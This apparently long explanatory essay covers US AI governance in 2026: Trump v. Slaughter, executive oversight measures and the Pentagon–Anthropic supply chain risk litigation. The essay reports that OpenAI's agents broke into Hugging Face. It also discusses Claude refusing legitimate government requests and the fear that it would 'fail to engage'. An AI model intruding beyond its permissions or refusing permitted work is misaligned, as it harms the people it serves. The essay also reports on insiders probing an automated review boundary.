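Several features of the American system make it easier to block legislation than to pass it. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the rule that lets a minority prolong debate indefinitely. Committees also protect their jurisdictions. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan wrote would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two sponsors split it into separate bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven of these cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.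 Obernolte, a senior member of the majority at the time, called it "a frustratingly slow process". Even after the Democrats' victory, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

The criticism that democracies are short-sighted also has some force. Data centres could soon raise electricity bills, and voters limited them in 46 of the 47 measures decided. An accident with an advanced model is a more distant and uncertain danger, and the federal bill that deals with it was still waiting for a vote. House members face an election every two years, which gives them little reason to spend effort on a danger that may come after they have left. Still, polls suggest that the public is less short-sighted, and repeated incidents could make the issue a higher priority. Legislators can also account for short-sightedness when they write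 laws, as Obernolte and Trahan did by making the main provisions of their draft expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Recent backsliding therefore explains very little of the absence of a federal AI law, and none of the inaction before 2025. Its effects are more visible in what has replaced legislation. A president who faces a passive Congress can threaten states' funding and rely on voluntary promises from companies without much fear of having to explain himself. The midterms may bring more oversight sooner than they bring a new law. To pass an AI law over Trump's opposition, Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers, which means at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House. If he were willing to sign, they would still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. A committee needs only its own majority to issue a subpoena, and Democrats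 have already promised investigations into chip exports and into how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

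## Presidential control over the agencies that oversee AI

The United States has no general AI law, so federal oversight of AI developers comes mostly from the executive branch. A centre in the Commerce Department tests models, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the companies, and the companies have made promises to the president. Whether any of this can restrain a developer, or the president himself, depends a good deal on who can dismiss the officials in charge. Congress used to be able to limit the president's power to dismiss some regulators, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court took away most of its ability to do so.

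### Why legislatures shield regulators

The United States usually protected regulators from presidential control by putting them in independent agencies, commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a stated cause such as neglect of duty. The FTC, which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair business practices, had five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. Congress wanted commissioners to stay long enough to master a technical subject, to make rules that would outlast an election, and to treat a company the same way whether or not the president liked its owner.

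These reasons also apply to AI. It takes specialists to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and developers plan data centres years ahead.

Protecting commissioners from removal made them less accountable. Voters cannot dismiss a commissioner, and under the old rule the president they elected usually couldn't either, so commissioners from a previous administration could obstruct a new one for years. The protection did not guarantee expertise either. William Humphrey, whose case gave independent agencies their legal footing, was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. As an FTC commissioner, he called his own agency "an instrument of oppression". Franklin Roosevelt fired him in 1933 without giving a cause, and in 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that Roosevelt had no right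 to do so.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but on 29 June 2026 six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

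Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws. Because the president cannot do this alone, he acts through officers who use his power. He can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss those he no longer trusts. Under some 80 statutes, the FTC writes binding rules, judges companies in its own proceedings and sues them for penalties. Roberts reasoned that all of this is executive power, so Congress may not protect the people who use it from dismissal.

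Roberts also argues that the old system failed to make independent agencies neutral as promised, because commissioners who need not fear the president tend to defer to Congress instead. In support, he cites a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. Under the Court's rule, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agrees that accountability matters but argues that it should not override all other constitutional values, such as continuity and impartial administration. She adds that the president already had plenty of influence over the FTC. He chose its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss commissioners who did the job badly, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built the modern government on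 the 1935 ruling. She concedes that nobody can be certain whether the new arrangement will work better, and argues that elected politicians should therefore make the choice.

For the governance of AI, the most useful opinion is the concurrence by Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in full. He points out that Congress gave independent agencies power to make law and judge disputes, perhaps only because it believed the president could not direct them. Those powers still exist, and in his words "they have just been reassigned to the President". So the ruling makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision, but it also puts many more decisions under one person. Congress will find it hard to take the powers back, since a president can veto the legislation.

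In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a conservative commentary that welcomes the ruling, Smith (2026) stresses that the power to dismiss regulators belongs to any president. A Democrat who takes office in 2029 could dismiss every regulator that Trump has chosen.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. He alleged that she had made false statements on mortgage documents, which she denies. Her term runs to 2038, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook* (2026). The justices voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continues.

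According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the majority held that a governor facing dismissal must get some account of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and Cook had received none of these. It also upheld governors' protection from dismissal without cause. The majority found that the founders feared even the suspicion of political meddling with money, and that the Federal Reserve continues the tradition of the first two national banks, which presidents did not fully control. But the justices declined to fully define "cause", Semafor reports, so a second attempt with better procedure might succeed.

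One could make a similar case for AI. If suspicion alone that a president is manipulating interest rates does damage, suspicion that he is manipulating the safety tests of powerful models might do damage too. Sotomayor asks why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority has no very good answer except history. That answer settles the matter for now, because the founders left no institution that an AI regulator could claim as a predecessor.

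### What kind of AI regulator Congress can still create

Congress can still create an AI agency and give it several members with fixed terms. But if the agency regulates companies, Congress can no longer protect its leaders from dismissal by the president. These limits are clearer for some agency designs than for others.

| Design | Can the law protect its leaders from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Commission that licenses developers, writes rules or sues | No |
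| Single director with the same powers | No, since a ruling in 2020 |
| Body that only investigates and informs Congress | Probably, if it stays outside the executive branch |
| Specialist court for AI disputes | Undecided |
| Technical staff below a removable head | Yes under older rulings, which are now in doubt |
| State regulator | Yes, if the state's own law allows it |

People who want a licensing system for powerful AI often take the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as their model, and Sotomayor lists it among the agencies the ruling is likely to transform. A law could still reserve seats on an AI commission for both parties, but a president could fire the members from the other party and leave their seats empty, as happened at the FTC. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that only Republicans remained at the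 FTC when the Court ruled.

An independent body that investigates AI accidents looks more promising. Roberts writes that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and he distinguishes gathering information from the power to sue. A board that collected incident reports, studied failures and published its findings for Congress might qualify. It would have little power over a company that refused to hand over documents, because suing for them could count as executive power. Sotomayor also lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't punish anyone, among the agencies at risk. An AI equivalent would be safest in the legislative branch, alongside Congress's own auditors.

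Whether the president can dismiss ordinary technical staff may matter more than whether he can dismiss any commissioner, because the staff run the tests. An 1886 precedent lets Congress restrict the dismissal of lower-ranking officers whom a department head appoints. The law firm Jones Day (2026) observes that *Slaughter* does not directly address such officers or civil servants but allows for arguments that the president may dismiss them too. The majority's reasoning somewhat supports those arguments, since it relies on a chain of dependence that runs down to the lowest officers.

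Congress could also limit the president's discretion by writing the testing requirements into the statute itself and letting state attorneys general, or people whom a model has harmed, enforce them in court. But detailed rules about AI go out of date quickly, and a Congress that takes years to pass one AI law is unlikely to revise it every year. A broad mandate would keep up with the technology, but it would give the president discretion that legislators may want to withhold.

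*Slaughter* also strengthens the case against displacing state law. The president cannot dismiss California's officials. If Congress replaced California's frontier law with a federal one that only a federal agency could enforce, companies would answer to regulators he could dismiss at will. A national standard could still be justified, but the president's power over federal regulators is a good reason to let states help enforce it.

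### Oversight by executive decision

Presidents had considerable control over AI oversight well before the ruling, because they created much of it themselves. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers report to the Commerce Department when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe how they protected the model and share their safety test results. This requirement was binding but lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration argued that Biden's policies held back American innovation.

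The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute to test models, and the institute continued for a few months after the revocation. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used national security as a pretext for regulation. Despite the new name, CAISI still tests American models under voluntary agreements, focusing on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also evaluates Chinese models for security flaws. It cannot order a developer to submit a model or delay a release.

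The administration has moved in more than one direction. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The order was apparently a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI).

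The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems. These sensible commitments cover much of what a first statute might require. But Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose who evaluates it and, to a large extent, how its models are tested. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

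The Accord has one possible enforcer, the FTC, which can punish deceptive business practices and has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. It could try the same with a company that announced independent audits and never held them. The Accord's vague wording would make such a case difficult, and commissioners whom the president can dismiss would decide whether to bring it.

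An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency has an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026). The inquiry has more legal force than any other current federal measure, because the FTC can demand documents and ask a court to compel a company that refuses. It is also the measure that *Slaughter* affects most directly. If the FTC dropped the inquiry for a bad reason, a Democratic commissioner might once have published a dissent, but the agency now has no Democratic commissioners.

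Four days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of its leaders and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government. Under its charter, it will also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and look for ways to respond better under existing powers.

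Ferguson's two roles are in tension. He leads the agency investigating the AI companies and also sits on a White House body meant to keep those companies ahead of China's. No source suggests that he has let one job influence the other, and it makes sense for an AI task force to include the consumer regulator. But the old protection existed for situations like this, where an investigation could embarrass a president who wants the industry to win.

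| Measure, as of December 2026 | Who can enforce it | Who can end it | What Congress can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (revoked) | The Commerce Department, while it lasted | Any president, and Trump did | Developers' reports went to the department, so committees had to ask |
| CAISI testing | Nobody, since developers take part by choice | The Commerce Secretary or the president, unless Congress writes it into law | Published evaluations and the budget, and the rest on request or by subpoena |
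| FTC inquiry | The FTC, with help from the courts | The commissioners, whom the president can dismiss | Confidential files if a committee asks, though the FTC must tell the company |
| White House Accord | Nobody directly | Any company, for itself | Nothing automatically, because auditors report to company boards |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody, since it only coordinates and advises | The president | Testimony from members who run agencies, but the White House can resist requests for its internal advice |

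The last column could change in January 2027, when Democratic committee chairs can start to subpoena companies as well as agencies. Subpoenas would let them see more of what the auditors find, but would not give CAISI or the Accord any binding authority.

### What unstable rules do to compliance

A rule that the next president can cancel is worth less to the public even while it is in force, because companies can see the cancellation coming. Suppose compliance costs a developer c dollars now. Let L be the loss it expects from breaking the rule, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and let p be the probability that the rule still exists when enforcement begins. A developer that cares only about money will comply if

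p × L > c

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a developer $10 million, and that ignoring it leads to an expected loss of $15 million if the rule survives. If the rule has a 90% chance of surviving, the expected cost of ignoring it is $13.5 million, so complying is cheaper. At 50%, that cost falls to $7.5 million, and ignoring the rule is cheaper. The government would have to raise the expected loss above $20 million to restore the incentive to comply. Doubt about a rule's survival therefore mainly weakens the incentive to take expensive, long-term precautions. A company will still submit a test report it has already written, but it may put off rebuilding its security until after the next election.

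Developers' real incentive to be careful is stronger than this, because California and the European Union require some of the same work, large customers ask about security, and a cancelled rule may come back stricter. After Trump revoked Biden's order, OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the government's testers, and in September 2025 both described weaknesses that CAISI had helped them find. But the reversal left the companies to decide how much to cooperate, and the administration's threats against state AI laws made the remaining binding rules less certain.

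AI rules should not always be hard to undo. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) studies the state's own use of AI and finds a danger in procedures that last. An agency that uses a language model to help decide cases needs fixed criteria and records so that others can check the results. In Peterson's model, the checking procedure sorts each proposed action into "pass" or "flag". Officials set up this system under one government, and a successor, who may be an autocrat, inherits it.

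Such a successor can study the boundary between decisions that pass review and those that fail. To turn a traditional agency against political opponents, he must persuade many officials to bend the rules, and some will refuse or talk to the press. With an automated review, his staff can revise a doubtful decision until it passes, then do the same in thousands of other cases. Peterson shows that better records and more uniform criteria deter blatant abuse at first. Beyond a certain point, improving both together can increase the risk of abuse, because the boundary becomes easier to learn. Later democratic governments may also struggle to remove a system that their administration has come to depend on.

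This result is theoretical and does not draw on data from real agencies. Peterson worries that insiders can keep testing the system, so he wants designers to make its boundary harder for insiders to learn while keeping the system open to oversight. He does not recommend giving up on audits or standard procedures. The result also matters for *Slaughter*, because a president who can replace an agency's leaders still needs its staff to carry out his orders, and a compliant automated procedure would reduce that need.

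### The argument for presidential control

Defenders of presidential control have a serious case. AI changes faster than Congress legislates, so someone must be able to act within weeks. The president is the only official elected by the whole country, while very few voters could name an FTC commissioner. And if an agency falls under the influence of the industry it regulates, or keeps a policy that voters have rejected, the president can correct it without waiting years for commissioners' terms to expire.

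The record supports them on speed. Biden's order came within a year of ChatGPT's release, and Congress still has no equivalent. The White House Accord came less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Biden used that speed to impose a duty and Trump used it to remove one, so it helps only whoever holds the office. It has also produced few binding rules. Trump's administration prefers this, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese firms and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports.

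The democratic argument is also partly right. Trump's party promised in 2024 to repeal Biden's order, he won, and he repealed it. An independent AI commission with a majority appointed by Biden might have blocked that choice until 2027 or later. The argument is weaker where it relies on voters to judge the results. Trump cannot run for president again, so voters can punish only his party, and very few of them decide their vote on AI. When auditors report to a company's board and an investigation is confidential, the public may also never learn that there was anything to blame the president for.

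The argument about captured agencies has the least support in the AI record. Roosevelt had good reason to want Humphrey gone, but no president has yet had to free an AI regulator from the industry's control. AI companies also have ready access to the White House. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, still advises him, as does Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which signed the Accord. Their advice may be good, and a president needs advice on AI. But the industry now has to persuade only the president, whereas to control a five-member commission with staggered terms, it would have to win over several people over several years.

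## Government pressure on AI companies and the protection of the courts

The federal government affects AI developers through much more than regulation. Agencies buy their models, license exports of AI chips, review mergers, and can investigate or prosecute companies. Officials can use these powers to reward a company they like or punish one they dislike without writing a rule that applies to everyone.

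The rule of law limits how far governments can pressure AI companies. Officials must state a legal ground for their actions and the facts behind it, and they must treat similar companies alike. A judge they do not control can check whether they did. Where those limits weaken, a developer that refuses to let its model do something dangerous has to consider the president's reaction as well as lost sales. Its safety policy may then last only as long as the company stays in the president's favour. The clearest American test of these limits so far began with a contract for Claude, the language model made by Anthropic.

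### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes few problems in the relationship until then. The department had cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed Claude to be used for analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. They prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without human control.

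In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

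On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

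Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, including business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

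### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises the department's position: the department, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes a democratic argument for this position. It argues that officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war, and that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep a private veto over lawful operations. Voters have no power to remove Amodei, as they can a president's party after a bad war.

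Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, the proposal was unworkable, because no commander can wait for a supplier's permission during an attack.

The democratic argument gives the department a good reason to choose another supplier. It is weaker on surveillance, because where Congress has not updated the law, the department's own lawyers decide much of what counts as "lawful". Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into individual profiles. Congress is also elected, so the argument supports a statute on military AI at least as strongly as it supports leaving the decision to Hegseth. It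 does not justify punishing a company that declines a contract and offers to help its replacement take over.

### One dispute in two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, section 3252 of the defence code and section 4713 of the general procurement code. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a section 4713 designation, as A&O Shearman's *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in California.

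In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled all three unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 was meant for adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that it gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors' unrelated business. The statute also required him to consider milder measures, and she found he had not shown that he did.

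The department's own papers were the best evidence of retaliation. It justified the designation solely with a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. He also warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. Government lawyers dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

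Lin's argument from timing is less convincing. She stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement, but Hegseth had set that date two days before the statement. The timing is therefore equally consistent with punishment for refusing the contract. However, Hegseth made the threat only after the dispute had reached the press, and Lin found no earlier mention of a supply chain risk in the department's records.

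But she rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage military purchasing during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

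Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he concluded the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. He also held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards had satisfied due process.

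The difference comes partly from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic's motives for restricting Claude do not matter.

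The courts also gave different weight to Claude's refusals. Lin discussed a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. The majority in Washington was right that a company can enforce its policies through training, even if it cannot change a model after delivery. The department has good reason to test every new model, as it already does, and to reject one that refuses legitimate orders.

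But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so this risk does not single out Anthropic. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, was more persuasive on that point. She argued that Congress wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat. Party does not fully explain the vote, since George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson and Trump appointed both judges in the majority.

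On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This argument is hard to accept because the majority's reading could apply to any supplier whose product has limits the department dislikes. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The section 4713 designation was still in force at the start of December.

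### How other developers responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. OpenAI accepted the principle of lawful use but said the agreement also protected against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. The department had found a developer whose terms it could accept, and Google and xAI were also supplying it with models.

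Others in the industry supported Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, as did four trade associations, including TechNet. Trade groups told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

One firm's refusal therefore could not bind the state. It still made things harder for the department, which gave itself six months to remove Claude and kept negotiating after the ban. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse intelligence and select targets.

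A contractual limit is also hard to enforce if the supplier cannot see how the customer uses its product. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and that such a use would not have violated the company's two restrictions. Unless developers build models that refuse illegal orders, only Congress can set a limit that holds for every supplier.

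### Ideological neutrality as a condition of sale

The government also has rules for the output of the AI models it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral and to be truthful when users ask for facts, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when it generated images.

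In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these standards into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works. If a supplier fails to correct a violation, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. The known effects so far are mostly contract terms and paperwork.

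Supporters have a strong free-speech argument that the government, when buying a tool for its own work, can ask for a neutral assistant just as it can ask for a neutral textbook. Companies remain free to sell other customers whatever they like. The Supreme Court has long allowed the government to decide which speech it will pay for.

Critics reply that the order itself is not neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, along with concepts such as systemic racism, but lists no conservative equivalents. A developer that wants federal business may also change the model it sells to everyone, because a separate version costs money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government may not use funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme, and critics could argue that the order has this effect in practice.

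The order is probably lawful if agencies apply it only to the models they buy. Anthropic's government version of Claude shows that a developer can supply a separate product, which weakens the critics' point about spillover. A more serious problem is that "neutral" is vague, so an official could call almost any answer about race or sex ideological. Judges could correct a biased decision, but a supplier that wants to keep the government as a customer may change its model's answers rather than go to court.

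The order at least states a standard for biased models and gives suppliers time to correct a problem. The administration did not use this procedure against Anthropic, although Trump called the company "woke". His ban stated no standard and gave the company no time to make corrections. Lin found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had issued orders to drop Anthropic's products because of his post.

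### Favours and access

Companies can also gain from political discretion. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips in China in return for export licences. Trump defended the arrangement by calling Nvidia's chip obsolete. But the payment did not reduce any danger the chip posed, and if it posed none, the companies should not have had to pay for a licence. The export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

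Both sides acknowledged that exchange. The evidence about donations is weaker. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a super PAC that supports Trump, and OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was banned. Amodei's internal memo claimed that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. The donation and the agreement are documented, but any connection between them is inferred. OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, which is enough to explain why the Pentagon chose OpenAI.

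Earlier contracts are also evidence against the view that companies simply bought favours. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump. Trump still threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies only a month before the awards, and xAI received its agreement despite the threat.

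Donations may still help donors get meetings and a sympathetic hearing, which rarely leave a public record. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a conflict of interest in advising Trump while the company needs export licences, whether or not his advice has ever helped it get one.

Courts are poorly placed to correct such favours. Anthropic could sue because the government had plainly harmed it, but a company that receives a favour has no reason to sue. A competitor must show that the favour caused it a specific injury before a judge will hear the case, and members of the public usually cannot sue. Exposing favouritism therefore falls mostly to Congress and the press, and congressional oversight is among the checks that V-Dem's experts think weakened most in 2025.

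### What the courts protected, and when

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | The California court suspends the ban, the boycott and the section 3252 designation | 27 |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation | 40 |
| 27 August | The California court rules against the government on the measures it had suspended | 181 |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation | 210 |

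The courts protected Anthropic's civilian business and its dealings with other companies, which mattered more to its survival than the Pentagon contract. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government complied with Lin's first order for more than five months while continuing to defend its actions. By April, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new model, Mythos. In September, the company signed the White House Accord, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its designation as a security risk.

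The government's actions did some harm to Anthropic's business even in 27 days. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about those actions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A company that wins in court may not recover lost revenue, because the main statute for challenging federal agencies does not provide for damages.

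The courts did not protect Anthropic's military business or its right to keep safety limits in a defence contract. Lin's ruling lets any agency drop Claude for a lawful reason, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon designate a supplier partly because of the restrictions in its product. The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude ended around 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the full court sides with Anthropic, the company could compete for military work again, but it would have to win back the Pentagon, which has already replaced it.

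## How accidents and dangers come to light

Anthropic could sue the government because it knew what the government had done to it. People at risk from an AI accident usually know much less. The first signs tend to appear inside a company or a classified programme, and voters, judges and legislators cannot respond until someone tells them about the fault.

Four things have to happen before a hidden fault leads to a public correction. Someone must notice the fault, which takes measurements and often scientists or testers independent of the organisation responsible. That person must be able to speak without losing their job or going to prison, which is why free expression and whistle-blower law matter. A journalist, inspector or legislator must then take up the warning and be independent enough to pursue it. Finally, a court, a regulator or the voters must be able to force a response.

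Each step depends on the one before it. If p₁ is the chance that someone notices and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the chances that each later step follows, then

Chance of correction = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of working, the whole chain works about 41% of the time. If employees become afraid to talk and the chance for that step falls to 20%, the chain works only about 10% of the time, even if the courts and elections work as well as before. These figures are invented, but they show why a country can keep competitive elections and still learn of few accidents. A second route, such as a foreign government detecting an accident with its own instruments, can make up for a broken step.

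### Sen's argument about famine

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known case that democracy prevents disasters by exposing them. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he showed that people can starve because they have lost the income to buy food, even where the total supply has barely fallen. A government can therefore often stop a famine cheaply, for example by paying people to build roads. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen adds that famines seldom affect more than 5 to 10% of a population and never starve the rulers, so rulers need some other reason to act, which elections give them. A free press adds to the pressure and tells the government where people are hungry. Sen concludes that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy.

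Sen mainly compares India and China. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people, and India has had nothing on that scale since independence. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed about 30 million. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and no newspaper could contradict them. Censorship also misled the leadership, which at the worst point, Sen writes, believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

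Critics of Amartya Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies point to famines under elected governments. Olivier Rubin's *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009) discusses Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sudan also had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south. Sen's defenders reply that the Sudanese government was at war with the region that starved and did not need its votes, and that Malawi and Niger were new democracies with weak institutions. These are fair points, but if every democracy that has a famine is judged not to have been functioning, no evidence could count against the claim.

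In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (2009), Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argue that even an elected government may find it politically rational to do nothing about a famine, particularly one that affects few of its people. They therefore make the testable prediction that democracies will have fewer famine deaths, but still some.

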